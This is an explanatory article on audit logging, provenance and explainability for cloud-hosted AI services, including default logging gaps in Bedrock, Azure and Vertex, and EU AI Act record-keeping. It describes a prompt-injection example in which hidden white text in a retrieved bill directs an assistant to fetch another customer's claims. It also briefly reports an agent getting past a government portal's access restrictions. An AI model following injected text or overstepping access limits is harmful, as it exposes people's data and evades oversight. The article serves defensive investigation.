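# Auditability and explainability as security requirements for cloud-hosted AI services

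## What audit logs, provenance records and explanations are, and which attacks call for them

A cloud-hosted AI service is an application whose language model (a program that generates text in reply to text) runs on another company's computers and answers requests over the internet. After an attack on such a service, investigators work from three kinds of evidence. An audit log is a time-ordered record of who did what to a system, which the system's owner keeps so that others can check it later. A provenance record documents where a model, dataset, document or output came from and what people or programs did to it. An explanation is an account of why a model produced a given output, drawn either from a measurement on the model or from text the model generates about that output.

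One company rarely holds all of this evidence. The model usually comes from a model provider, runs in a cloud provider's data centres, and serves an application that a customer of both has built for its users. When something goes wrong, the victim may depend on someone else's records. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) gives two examples involving agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop to carry out a task. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. The agency concerned, Services Australia, received notice twelve weeks later, on 10 September. In July, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and four days later OpenAI linked its own agents to it.

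### One request and the companies that handle it

Suppose an insurer offers its policyholders a chat assistant. The insurer wrote the application and keeps its policy documents in a searchable store. It uses one of Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that sells access to models from many makers. A policyholder asks whether the policy covers a burst pipe. The application checks the login, searches the document store and builds a prompt from the insurer's standing instructions, the clauses it found and the question. It signs the request with the insurer's own credentials and sends it to Bedrock. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a claims database that a software vendor runs. The application queries the database, sends the result back to the model and passes the final answer to the policyholder.

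Only the insurer's application has the whole exchange. The document store's operator sees a search and the clauses it returned. The database vendor sees a query made with the insurer's credentials, but not the conversation that led to it. AWS receives the full prompt but can identify only the insurer as the sender, unless the application passes along the policyholder's identity. Anthropic sees none of the exchange. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each model provider's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, and the provider has no access to those accounts or to the logs, prompts and outputs.

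How long AWS keeps prompts and responses depends on the model. AWS's *Data retention* lists Claude Opus 4.8 among the models that allow zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and responses after answering. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, customers without a special exemption must let AWS keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days and let its staff review them. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its automatic classifiers flag, also for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

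These terms can change within months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched on Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use it only with a setting that let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30-day retention and human review. AWS's launch instructions stated the same condition. AWS has since stopped sharing content with model providers and calls the old setting "legacy". An investigator therefore has to establish which terms applied on the day of the attack.

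A customer can also get the same model through different cloud services, where different companies process the text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts on that service, while AWS handles identity and billing. AWS warns that its standard audit reports do not cover this service and that customers must do their own checks. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft's cloud whether the machines belong to Microsoft or to Anthropic. Each response includes two request numbers, and support staff need both to find the request in the two companies' systems. Microsoft states that prompts to the models it hosts itself, including OpenAI's, do not reach the model's maker.

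| Route to the model | Company that runs it | Does the model provider process the prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No, as of late 2026 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on Microsoft's or its own machines | Yes |
| OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts | Microsoft | No |

### Who did it, where it came from, and why

Suppose the insurer's assistant has sent one policyholder's claim history to a stranger. The audit log shows an investigator which login opened the conversation, which credentials signed the request and when the application queried the claims database. The provenance records show which version of which document reached the model, who uploaded it and which version of the model answered. Neither shows why the model requested that claim history. That requires an explanation, such as an attribution, which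 estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Explanations can mislead, because a model's stated reason for an action may differ from what caused it.

An agent reads web pages, database results and messages from other agents, and any of these can influence what it does next. Goli argues that without provenance records, investigators can use audit logs to reconstruct an agent's actions but cannot reliably establish what influenced them.

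Audit logs for AI services come in two forms. A management log records the caller's identity and address, the time and the operation for each call to the cloud service, but not the text sent to or returned by the model. A content log records that text, which consists of prompts, retrieved documents, responses and tool calls.

AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* gives a sample entry from CloudTrail, the company's general logging service. The entry records that a user named "userxyz" called the operation InvokeModel on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on 11 October 2023 at 21:58:59 UTC, from the address 192.0.2.0. The response field is empty, and the entry does not show what picture the user asked for.

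CloudTrail records calls like this one by default, though not every model call. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, model calls on Bedrock's newer endpoint are "data events", which CloudTrail captures only if the customer turns on logging for them. Bedrock's content log, which AWS calls model invocation logging, collects the full request and response, but it is also off until the customer switches it on. A customer may have good reason to hesitate, since the log gathers in one place everything confidential that users have typed. But if the customer switches it on only after an attack, the log won't contain any text from that attack.

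### Accountability beside confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality (people without a right to data cannot read it), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (the service works when its users need it). Standards bodies add accountability, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as the security goal that requires "actions of an entity to be traced uniquely to that entity". The uses NIST lists for accountability include deterrence, fault isolation, intrusion detection, recovery after an incident, legal action and non-repudiation (the person who acted cannot credibly deny it). The software quality standard ISO 25010:2023 defines accountability in almost the same way, and arc42, a reference site for software architects, lists accountability under security.

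Confidentiality, integrity and availability are not enough on their own. Someone who steals the insurer's key can use the model to write fraudulent emails without reading policyholders' data, changing files or slowing the service down. Apart from the secrecy of the key, all three goals are still met. The insurer pays for the emails and may be held responsible for them, and its only defence is a record that lets others see that someone else made the calls.

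Teaching material from Tampere University distinguishes accountability from intrusion detection, which looks for attacks but need not identify the attacker. According to the same material, logs do not automatically prove that an action took place. A log can preserve its entries perfectly and still be wrong if somebody manipulated the information before it was logged.

In ordinary software, an audit log and the program's code are often enough to explain an incident. A developer who has the right version of the code and the input can follow the program line by line, find the faulty rule that released the claim history, and run the program again to confirm it. A language model's code mostly multiplies the input by billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. No one can read through the weights and find a rule about claim histories. Many services also choose words partly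 at random, so a second run on the same input may give a different answer.

Microsoft points out that with generative AI, the user's input can shape the output more than the application's designers do. Instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, so a sentence in a retrieved document can work as a command. An investigator who has the insurer's code but no content log is therefore missing some of the instructions the model received.

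### Five attacks

A management log is best suited to attacks that use stolen credentials. A thief with a valid key can run models at the customer's expense or weaken the customer's protections, and the log records the identity, address and time of each call. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, searches CloudTrail logs for signs of such misuse. AWS gives the example of a user who logs in from a new location and removes the filters on a model's input and output. The log identifies the key but not the person using it, and it cannot distinguish between programs or agents that share an account. Only the content log records what the thief asked the model to do.

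In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, so that the model follows them. The insurer's assistant might retrieve a repair bill with a line of white text on a white page instructing it to look up another customer's claims. In the management log, this request looks like any other, with the usual credentials and address. The content log contains the hidden line, and the provenance record of the bill shows who uploaded it. If the prompt held a dozen documents, the investigator also needs an explanation to establish which one caused the lookup. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for weak settings, warns that without Bedrock's content log, injection attempts and misuse of credentials may both go unnoticed.

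Poisoning means planting false or malicious material in training data or in the documents a model retrieves. Pakmehr, Aßmuth and colleagues (2023), in *Security Challenges for Cloud or Fog computing-Based AI Applications*, describe an insider who disrupts a model by adding wrongly labelled examples to its training set. They consider systems that retrain on locally gathered data especially vulnerable, because no expert supervises the collection. The damage may surface months later in answers to harmless requests, and a log of those requests doesn't contain the cause. An investigator needs the dataset's provenance record to find who supplied the bad examples and which versions of the model were trained on them.

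An attacker can also copy a model through its interface, by sending it many requests and training another model on the answers. *Security Tips For Your AI Cloud Infrastructure*, by Garcia of the security firm NCC Group, notes that monitoring can detect the large number of requests, but that customers of most cloud AI services have to set up this monitoring themselves. The management log shows the volume of requests. If the attacker spreads them over many accounts to keep each one's volume low, the content log is useful because it shows whether the questions systematically cover the model's abilities. On Bedrock, the model provider sees none of these requests and must rely on AWS to notice them.

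In a silent replacement, the service keeps running, but with a different model from the one the customer believes it is using. An intruder may have altered the weights, which Pakmehr and colleagues treat as a separate danger from poisoned data, or an operator may have swapped in another version without notice. Audit logs of requests are of limited help because the model name in a log entry is only a label. In Microsoft Foundry, customers can give a deployment any name, and Anthropic instructs them to use that name in their requests, even if it differs from the model's own. To detect a replacement, the customer needs a provenance record that ties the label to a particular set of weights, such as a version history with a cryptographic signature that fails to match if anyone changes the file.

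### Who answers for which part

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under the shared responsibility model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes the provider as responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer as responsible for security "in" it. For Bedrock, AWS is responsible for the infrastructure, while the customer controls its own content and configures the services it uses, including activity logging. The customer's share depends on the product. A company that rents bare machines and installs its own model is responsible for nearly everything above the hardware, while a company that buys a finished assistant is responsible for much less. Microsoft divides an AI system into platform, application and usage layers, and generally makes whoever performs a task responsible for its security.

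A weakness in a lower layer endangers the data in the layer above, so Pakmehr and colleagues want the parties to define their duties most carefully at the boundaries between their areas of responsibility. Adding a model provider creates more of these boundaries and more room for dispute. According to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), vendors' responses have left it unclear who must fix flaws in AI systems and agents.

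The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has tried to settle the matter. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) makes the model provider a separate party and works through a prompt injection that gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud provider answers for the isolation between customers that limits how far the damage spreads.
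- The application's developer answers for the input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and preparing a response to incidents.

CoSAI expects that, without such a division, the model provider will blame the configuration, the cloud provider will blame its customer, and the application team will blame the model's limits.

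CoSAI requires exactly one accountable party for each component, yet for applications on a managed platform its table marks responsibility for retrieved documents as "shared". This is a serious weakness because retrieved documents are a main channel for prompt injection. The evidence is also divided. Under the framework, records of an agent's behaviour come from the application's developer and its agent software supplier, filter settings from the platform, and training data documentation from the model provider. On Bedrock, Anthropic would therefore be accountable for how easily its model follows an injected instruction that Anthropic has not seen. The insurer can keep the instruction in its content log, but it can't test why the model followed it without access to the weights, which it doesn't have.

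## Deciding what an AI service must record and how long to keep it

After an attack, an AI service can provide only the evidence it was already set up to save. Designers can choose what to save by working backwards from possible attacks. For each attack, they list the questions an investigator would ask, identify when the system holds the answers, and make the software save them at that point.

### From attacks to a list of events

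In the case of the repair bill with an instruction hidden in white text, an investigator would ask which document carried the instruction, who uploaded it, what the model did after reading it and whose permissions it used. The application can record the document's number and version when it retrieves the bill. The hidden line then reaches the model inside the prompt, next to the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt). Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), an engineering blog post, recommends saving the prompt just before the application sends it to the model, because that is the only time all of it exists in one place. The application can record the details of the claims lookup a moment later, when it checks the model's tool request before running it.

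When a key is stolen, investigators need to know when the misuse began, where it came from and what the thief changed. A thief who turns off the filters or the log itself leaves a trace only if the service records changes to its own settings. A gap in the log can also be evidence. CEN's draft European logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so a service that normally writes thousands of entries an hour should create a record when it writes none.

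To reveal copying, the service has to log the number of requests per account and the text of the questions. It also has to record each change to the data or the model to reveal poisoning and silent replacement.

| Event | Fields to record | Attacks it helps to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| A user signs in | User, session number, login method, address, time | Stolen credentials |
| The application calls the model | Credentials, run and step number, time, model version, amount of text, the cloud provider's request number | Stolen credentials, copying |
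| The application builds the prompt | System prompt version, a fingerprint of each part, location of the full text | Prompt injection |
| The application retrieves a document | Search terms, document number and version, uploader | Prompt injection, poisoning |
| The model answers | Exact output, decisions of the safety filters | Prompt injection, copying |
| The model requests a tool | Tool and version, arguments, permission used, approver, result | Prompt injection |
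| Someone changes a setting | Person or program, old value, new value, time | Stolen credentials, silent replacement |
| Someone changes the model or its data | Supplier, dataset version, training run, fingerprint of the weights | Poisoning, silent replacement |

The run and step numbers link the records in the table. Without them, an investigator who found a suspicious claims lookup would have to guess from the timestamps which of several simultaneous conversations caused it.

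Published lists agree on much of this. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' security, requires an AI system to log the exact input, the time, the user account, the origin of the request, the exact output and the model version. Its list has no separate field for tool calls or for the person who uploaded a document, so a company could comply and still be unable to trace the repair bill to its author. OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, adds the system prompt version and the safety filter's decision in *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, a chapter of its standard for AI applications. But OWASP's default is to leave the text of prompts and responses out of the log, while HITRUST requires that text word for word. The difference stems from privacy concerns, and a company that must meet both lists has to document why it departs from OWASP's default.

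The table has a field for the approver because human decisions should be recorded too. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was supposed to check it, and that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't show this. If a claims handler at the insurer clicked "approve" on the stranger's lookup, the investigator needs to know what was on the handler's screen at the time.

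### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act cover systems that it classes as "high-risk", in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services. These high-risk uses include risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so the duties cover a system that sets health insurance prices. They probably don't cover an assistant that answers questions about burst pipes.

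In the Act, "provider" means the company that puts an AI system into service under its own name, and "deployer" means the organisation that uses the system. An insurer that builds a pricing system and uses it under its own brand is therefore both, even if Anthropic made the underlying model and AWS hosts it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article specifies which fields to log only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the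 input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 19*. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* explains that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. The duty covers only logs under the company's own control, so an insurer need not obtain logs that AWS holds. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can shorten the period.

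A log that meets the three purposes in Article 12 can help investigators after an attack, although none of the purposes mentions attacks. The appliedAI Institute matches the first purpose to records of the inputs that triggered unwanted behaviour and to version records that trace a model back to its training data. An investigator would use the input records for a prompt injection and the version records for data poisoning.

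The Act's explicit security duty is in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. The adopted text of the 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) restates that a system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires products to record relevant internal activity, including access to data, services and functions and changes to them, though the user may opt out. This requirement is closer to what a company investigating a break-in needs than anything in Article 12.

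These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a regulation published that July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), stand-alone systems such as those for hiring must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed to set the deadlines only once technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

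Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 comes under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A pricing system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without Article 12 logs. A dated record of model versions and settings would help settle any dispute over whether a later change was a substantial modification.

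### Two logging standards still in draft

Article 12 leaves it to technical standards to specify which events a company should log. Two are forthcoming: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and EN 18229-1, a European standard that builds on it and connects it to the Act.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of the international draft, makes risk the main reason for logging. The company must consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of them matter and which to log. The draft names several occasions for logging, and two concern security directly: a potential attack during operation, and an adversarial attack that automatic monitoring detects. It suggests logging more often during a cyberattack. An entry can hold a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level.

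The draft gives companies wide discretion. It requires them to make events traceable to one another only where this is technically feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk. The insurer therefore could not learn from a certificate of conformity whether a supplier keeps prompts. It would learn more from the supplier's technical documentation, because the draft requires the supplier to justify its choice of events and the accuracy of its timestamps, and to specify what happens when the log runs out of memory.

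VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what the 2025 draft says to log. Most of it concerns errors: codes, messages, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. This is a poor fit for prompt injection. When the assistant looks up a stranger's claims, every component works as designed, so an error log won't record the attack unless a filter recognises it.

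EN 18229-1, a CEN draft, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Such logs could reveal that a system had been replaced without notice. But the draft counts only harm to people's health and fundamental rights, and it treats a threat to the AI system as a hazard only if the threat is itself a source of such harm. A leaked claim history would count because it violates a person's privacy, but using a stolen key to run up the insurer's bill probably would not. A company that logged only what this standard requires might therefore have no record of the theft.

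Neither standard was final when Smith reviewed them in June (*Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, the last stage before publication. The German standards body DIN still lists its German edition as a project (*Artificial intelligence*). EN 18229-1 was less advanced. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027.

That is later than the standards bodies intended. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish the main AI Act standards by the last quarter of 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard before companies that follow it can be presumed to comply with the Act. If the standards are finished on time, the Commission will have six months for that review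 before the first high-risk duties apply, and companies will have the time left after the review to adapt their systems.

### Security catalogues for cloud services

Cloud security catalogues start from attacks and access rather than harm to people, so they cover the theft of a key. C5, the German government's catalogue for general cloud services, requires providers to let customers see who accessed which data or function and when, according to the paraphrase in The Art of Service's *C5 (Germany) PSS-04*. Customers must also be able to see changes to security and logging settings, so they could tell if a thief had switched off the filters.

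The *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), extends C5 to AI services built on standard machine learning. It is voluntary and treats explainability as part of security. Criteria EX-01 and EX-02 require the cloud provider to analyse systematically whether its service needs explanations and, if so, to take suitable measures. According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the audit report must document the need, the measures and their limitations, so that customers can judge them for their own purposes.

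These criteria require the provider to examine the question, but the provider decides the answer and may conclude that its service needs no explanations. An auditor can check little beyond whether the provider followed a procedure. BSI concedes that how far explainability can be audited is an open question. It does not choose the auditors or review their reports, and no certification procedure exists. AIC4 predates the current generation of language models and agents, and BSI has decided not to update it while international work continues. BSI's newer *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) is aimed at banks and insurers.

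The most current catalogue is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which released version 1.1 in June 2026. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), the matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including a new model security domain with 13 controls in areas such as model integrity and weight protection. A published mapping connects the matrix to the AI Act, so a company can reuse some of its security evidence for product safety.

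Three controls in Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) are relevant to the event table. The first requires every identity's activities to be identifiable through a unique ID, and directs auditors to look for ways of detecting shared credentials. This addresses the problem of several agents using one account. The second allows only authorised identities to change a model's output after the fact, with a log of each change. The third limits each agent to the tools its task requires, but its audit steps cover consent and identity mapping and don't test which tools an agent can reach. A customer who relies on a supplier's audit against this third control should ask what the auditor examined.

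### Storage and retention

Storing records costs little for a chatbot but can cost much more for agents. Suppose a service handles one million requests a day and each record, including prompt and response, is 8 kilobytes, or a few pages of text. The service would store 8 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 terabytes in six months. An agent with a long context may send 2 megabytes per request, which at the same volume adds up to 2 terabytes a day, or about 366 terabytes in six months. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte per month, keeping six months of records would cost about $30 a month for the chatbot and $7,300 for the agent.

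Most of the agent's log volume is repeated text. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the application usually resends the whole history at each step. Suppose a run has 50 steps and each adds 80 kilobytes, so that the last prompt is 4 megabytes long. Logging every prompt in full takes 80 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) kilobytes, or 102 megabytes, although the run contains only 4 megabytes of distinct text. If the log stores each new piece once and lists the pieces that made up each prompt, the 366 terabytes shrink to about 14. The saving is smaller when an agent rewrites or condenses its history.

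How long to keep the log depends on how long attacks go unnoticed. In *M-Trends 2025*, Google's incident response firm Mandiant reported that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 went undiscovered for a median of 11 days. The median was 26 days when someone outside the organization reported the intrusion. Some intrusions go undiscovered for months. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives an average of 241 days, though that figure also includes the time taken to contain the breach.

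Model and cloud providers delete their copies sooner than that. Darinor gives OpenAI's default retention period for its API as 30 days, and AWS applies the same limit to the content it retains on Bedrock. Thirty days covers the typical intrusion in Mandiant's figures, but leaves only four days to react when the warning comes from outside the organization. It would not have covered the Australian government portal, whose operator heard about the OpenAI agent's visit twelve weeks later, when a 30-day copy would have been gone for almost eight weeks.

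Under zero data retention, a customer that doesn't keep its own content log loses the text of an attack as soon as the model has answered. Zero data retention therefore makes sense for a customer that keeps its own log, but is dangerous for one that assumes the provider can help later. It also leaves the provider without material for investigating misuse across many customers, which may be one reason AWS does not offer it for every model.

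The AI Act's six-month retention period would be long enough for the Australian case but not for IBM's average. CEN's draft of EN 18229-1 has a better principle for the worst cases. If the harm is irreversible, the company must keep the log until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

### What a content log exposes

Keeping logs longer also increases how much can leak. Policyholders tell an assistant about illnesses, divorces and burglaries, and employees paste in contracts, passwords and source code. A thief who copies the content log gets all of this, and may learn more than by breaking into the claims database. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

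European data protection law also requires companies to collect no more personal data than a purpose needs and to delete it when the purpose ends. Preparing for a possible attack is a legitimate purpose, but a weak justification for keeping every conversation indefinitely. The ISO draft reflects this tension but does not resolve it. CEN's text requires the company to explain and justify its privacy constraints in the technical documentation, but lets the company decide how to balance privacy against record-keeping.

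A court can also override a provider's decision about how long to keep records. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's output for copies of their articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

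The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved this on 9 October. OpenAI could resume normal deletion for conversations after 26 September, but it had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts that the publishers flagged. In November Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A court can therefore override a provider's promise to delete data after 30 days, and it can also override a customer's schedule for deleting security logs.

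### Keeping less than everything

Redaction removes sensitive details before they reach the log. OWASP recommends that software automatically mask personal data, credentials and trade secrets in prompts and outputs. This reduces the damage of a leak, but it can destroy evidence. If the log shows that the assistant sent "[NAME]'s claim history" to a stranger, the insurer doesn't know whom to warn. A better method is to replace each person's name or policy number with a consistent code and store the key to the codes elsewhere. An investigator can then follow one person through the log and identify them if necessary. Automatic filters still miss some details, such as a rare illness that a policyholder describes without giving a name.

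Hashing turns a text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Darinor suggests keeping both a hash of the prompt and the full text, since the hash proves what the model received and the text explains it. With only a hash, an investigator who already has the repair bill can hash it and look for a match in the log, but can't recover a hidden line. This works only if the application hashes each document separately, because matching a hash of the whole prompt requires reconstructing every character of it. Hashing also doesn't make short data anonymous. If policy numbers have eight digits, a computer can hash all 100 million of them in minutes and find which one is in the log.

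Sealed storage keeps the full text but makes it hard to open. The application encrypts each record with a public key, and two people who must act together hold the private key offline. An attacker who takes over the application can read conversations from that moment on, but not the older ones. However, nobody can search sealed records for attacks, so any automatic detection has to run before the records are sealed. A court can also order the two people to decrypt them.

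The fourth compromise is to keep everything briefly and a summary for longer. At the agents' 2 terabytes a day, 90 days of full text come to 180 terabytes before removing repetition. A summary with the fields from the event table, but not the text, might take 1 kilobyte per request, or 365 gigabytes a year, which is less than a fifth of one day's full text. The summary should consist of fixed fields rather than prose written by a language model, because a model might leave out an unusual sentence that matters or follow an instruction hidden in the conversation. Anything that a filter or an employee has flagged should stay in full until someone has investigated it.

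The insurer could sensibly combine several of these by sealing the full text for at least 90 days, which would have covered the Australian case with six days to spare, and keeping the summaries and hashes for a year or more. If its system were high-risk, it would also have to check that the summaries alone satisfied the Act's six-month minimum. Records of training data and model versions need to be kept longest, because poisoned data can do damage for as long as a model trained on it remains in use. These records take up little space, and they contain no conversations unless the insurer trains its models on its customers' chats.

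## Switching on a cloud provider's logs and finding what they leave out

The insurer's application can write many of the records in the event table, but some have to come from the companies that host the model. If a thief uses the insurer's stolen key to call Bedrock directly, the call bypasses the application, so only AWS can record it. Settings that the insurer may never have looked at determine whether AWS records the call and whether the record includes any text.

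### What Amazon Bedrock records

Bedrock's management log, CloudTrail, starts recording when a customer opens an AWS account. The free version keeps entries for 90 days. To keep them longer, the customer has to create a "trail", which copies them to storage the customer controls. IBM puts the average time to find and contain a breach at 241 days, by which point the free version would no longer hold entries from the breach's first months.

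On Bedrock's standard endpoint (the web address that receives the calls), most calls to a model are management events, which CloudTrail records by default. Much of the related activity counts as data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns them on and pays a fee. These include all calls to agents built with Bedrock's own agent service, searches of document stores (which AWS calls "knowledge bases"), and the decisions of Bedrock's content filters ("guardrails"). If the insurer kept its policy documents in a Bedrock knowledge base, the default log would show that someone called a model but not that anyone had searched the documents.

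Turning on data events fills these gaps. An entry can then show, for example, that a filter blocked a prompt for containing an email address. But if the application team chose one guardrail and head office imposed another, the entry lists both results without identifying which guardrail produced each one.

When a model streams its answer piece by piece, CloudTrail writes one entry for the call and another when the answer ends, both with the same user, address and operation. An investigator who counts both entries will count each of the thief's streamed calls twice. Only the later entry records how many tokens (word fragments) the model read and wrote, which the investigator can use to estimate how much text the thief obtained.

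The content log records the text itself. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that this log covers one account in one region, the AWS term for a geographic area containing a group of its data centres. If the insurer turns the log on in Frankfurt and the thief calls a model in Oregon, the log will not record the call. Attackers who steal a key sometimes check whether this log is on before they start.

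Each entry holds the request number, the time, the model, the caller's identity, the prompt and the answer. AWS fills in every field except the request metadata, which the application can use for its own labels. The insurer could put a session number there to connect AWS's record to one policyholder's conversation.

Other settings determine how much the log keeps. An entry can hold 100 kilobytes of prompt and 100 of answer. Anything larger goes to a separate file in Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service. A customer who sends the log only to CloudWatch, AWS's searchable log store, therefore also has to specify an S3 location, or the log will lack the longest prompts, such as the 4-megabyte one at the end of the agent run in the previous section. The customer also chooses whether to log text, images, video and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). If the insurer logs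 only text and a policyholder uploads a photograph of a repair bill with an instruction written on it, the log won't contain the photograph.

The content log doesn't work on Bedrock's newer endpoint, "bedrock-mantle", where model calls are data events. A developer who moves the insurer's assistant to the new endpoint therefore stops the content log, and also stops the other log unless someone has turned on data events. AWS warns that even then the entries carry a different source name, so searches and alarms written for the old endpoint will miss them.

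Agents also produce telemetry, which is a record their software sends out as it runs. A "span" describes one step, such as a tool call, including when it started and ended, and a "trace" links the spans that belong to one request. CloudTrail's files don't keep entries in any particular order, but with a trace an investigator can see that the assistant retrieved the repair bill, called the model and then queried the claims database.

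On AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, most of this telemetry is off at first. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*, customers mainly receive metrics, which are totals and averages such as the number of sessions. Metrics can reveal a sudden rise in activity, but they can't reveal whose claims the agent looked up. AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources* sets out what the customer has to do to get more:

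- turn on trace search once for the account;
- turn on tracing for each agent, memory store, tool and gateway (the component through which an agent reaches outside tools);
- add a software library to the agent's code, and pass a session number with each request;
- choose where to store the logs of memory stores and gateways, because AWS doesn't choose a place for them;
- write logging code for the built-in browser and code interpreter, which produce no logs of their own by default.

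A customer who turns on only some of the logs may have a trace of an agent's steps but no record of the program that the agent ran in one of them. Paying for more logs did not always help. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*, written while AgentCore was still in preview, notes that AWS removed the contents of requests and responses from the gateway's data events, so the events showed that a tool call took place but not what the agent asked for.

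### The equivalents at Microsoft and Google

What Microsoft logs depends heavily on which product a customer uses. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, Microsoft writes an audit record for each exchange at no extra charge. The record lists the user, the time, the model and the files Copilot opened, with each file's confidentiality label. It can also flag a file in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection, so an investigator might identify a malicious document without reading any conversations. The record identifies messages by number but doesn't include their text, which is stored in the user's mailbox. Staff with the right permissions can retrieve it with Microsoft's legal search tool.

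These records exist only if auditing is on for the whole organisation. Microsoft says auditing is on by default for most organisations and advises customers to check. Recording employees' use of other companies' AI applications is a separate, paid feature that the customer has to turn on.

A company that builds its own application on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting service for OpenAI's models, has less logging by default. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* explains that Azure keeps no resource logs, which record individual calls, until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting" and chooses where to send them. According to Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, the built-in logs on Foundry, the wider platform, also omit prompts and answers. To log those, the customer has to route calls through API Management, a separate Azure service that sits between the application and the model.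 A thief with the model's key could bypass API Management by calling the model directly, unless the customer also blocks direct calls.

Google's Vertex AI divides its logs similarly. According to Google's documentation, the Admin Activity log records changes to settings. Customers can't turn it off, and Google keeps its entries for 400 days. Calls to a model go in the Data Access log, which is off by default and keeps entries for 30 days unless the customer chooses another period. Recording the prompts and answers requires a third feature, request-response logging, which copies them to a table in BigQuery, Google's database service. To save money, the customer can choose to log only a fraction of calls. A customer who logs one call in ten has a 90% chance of missing any particular malicious prompt.

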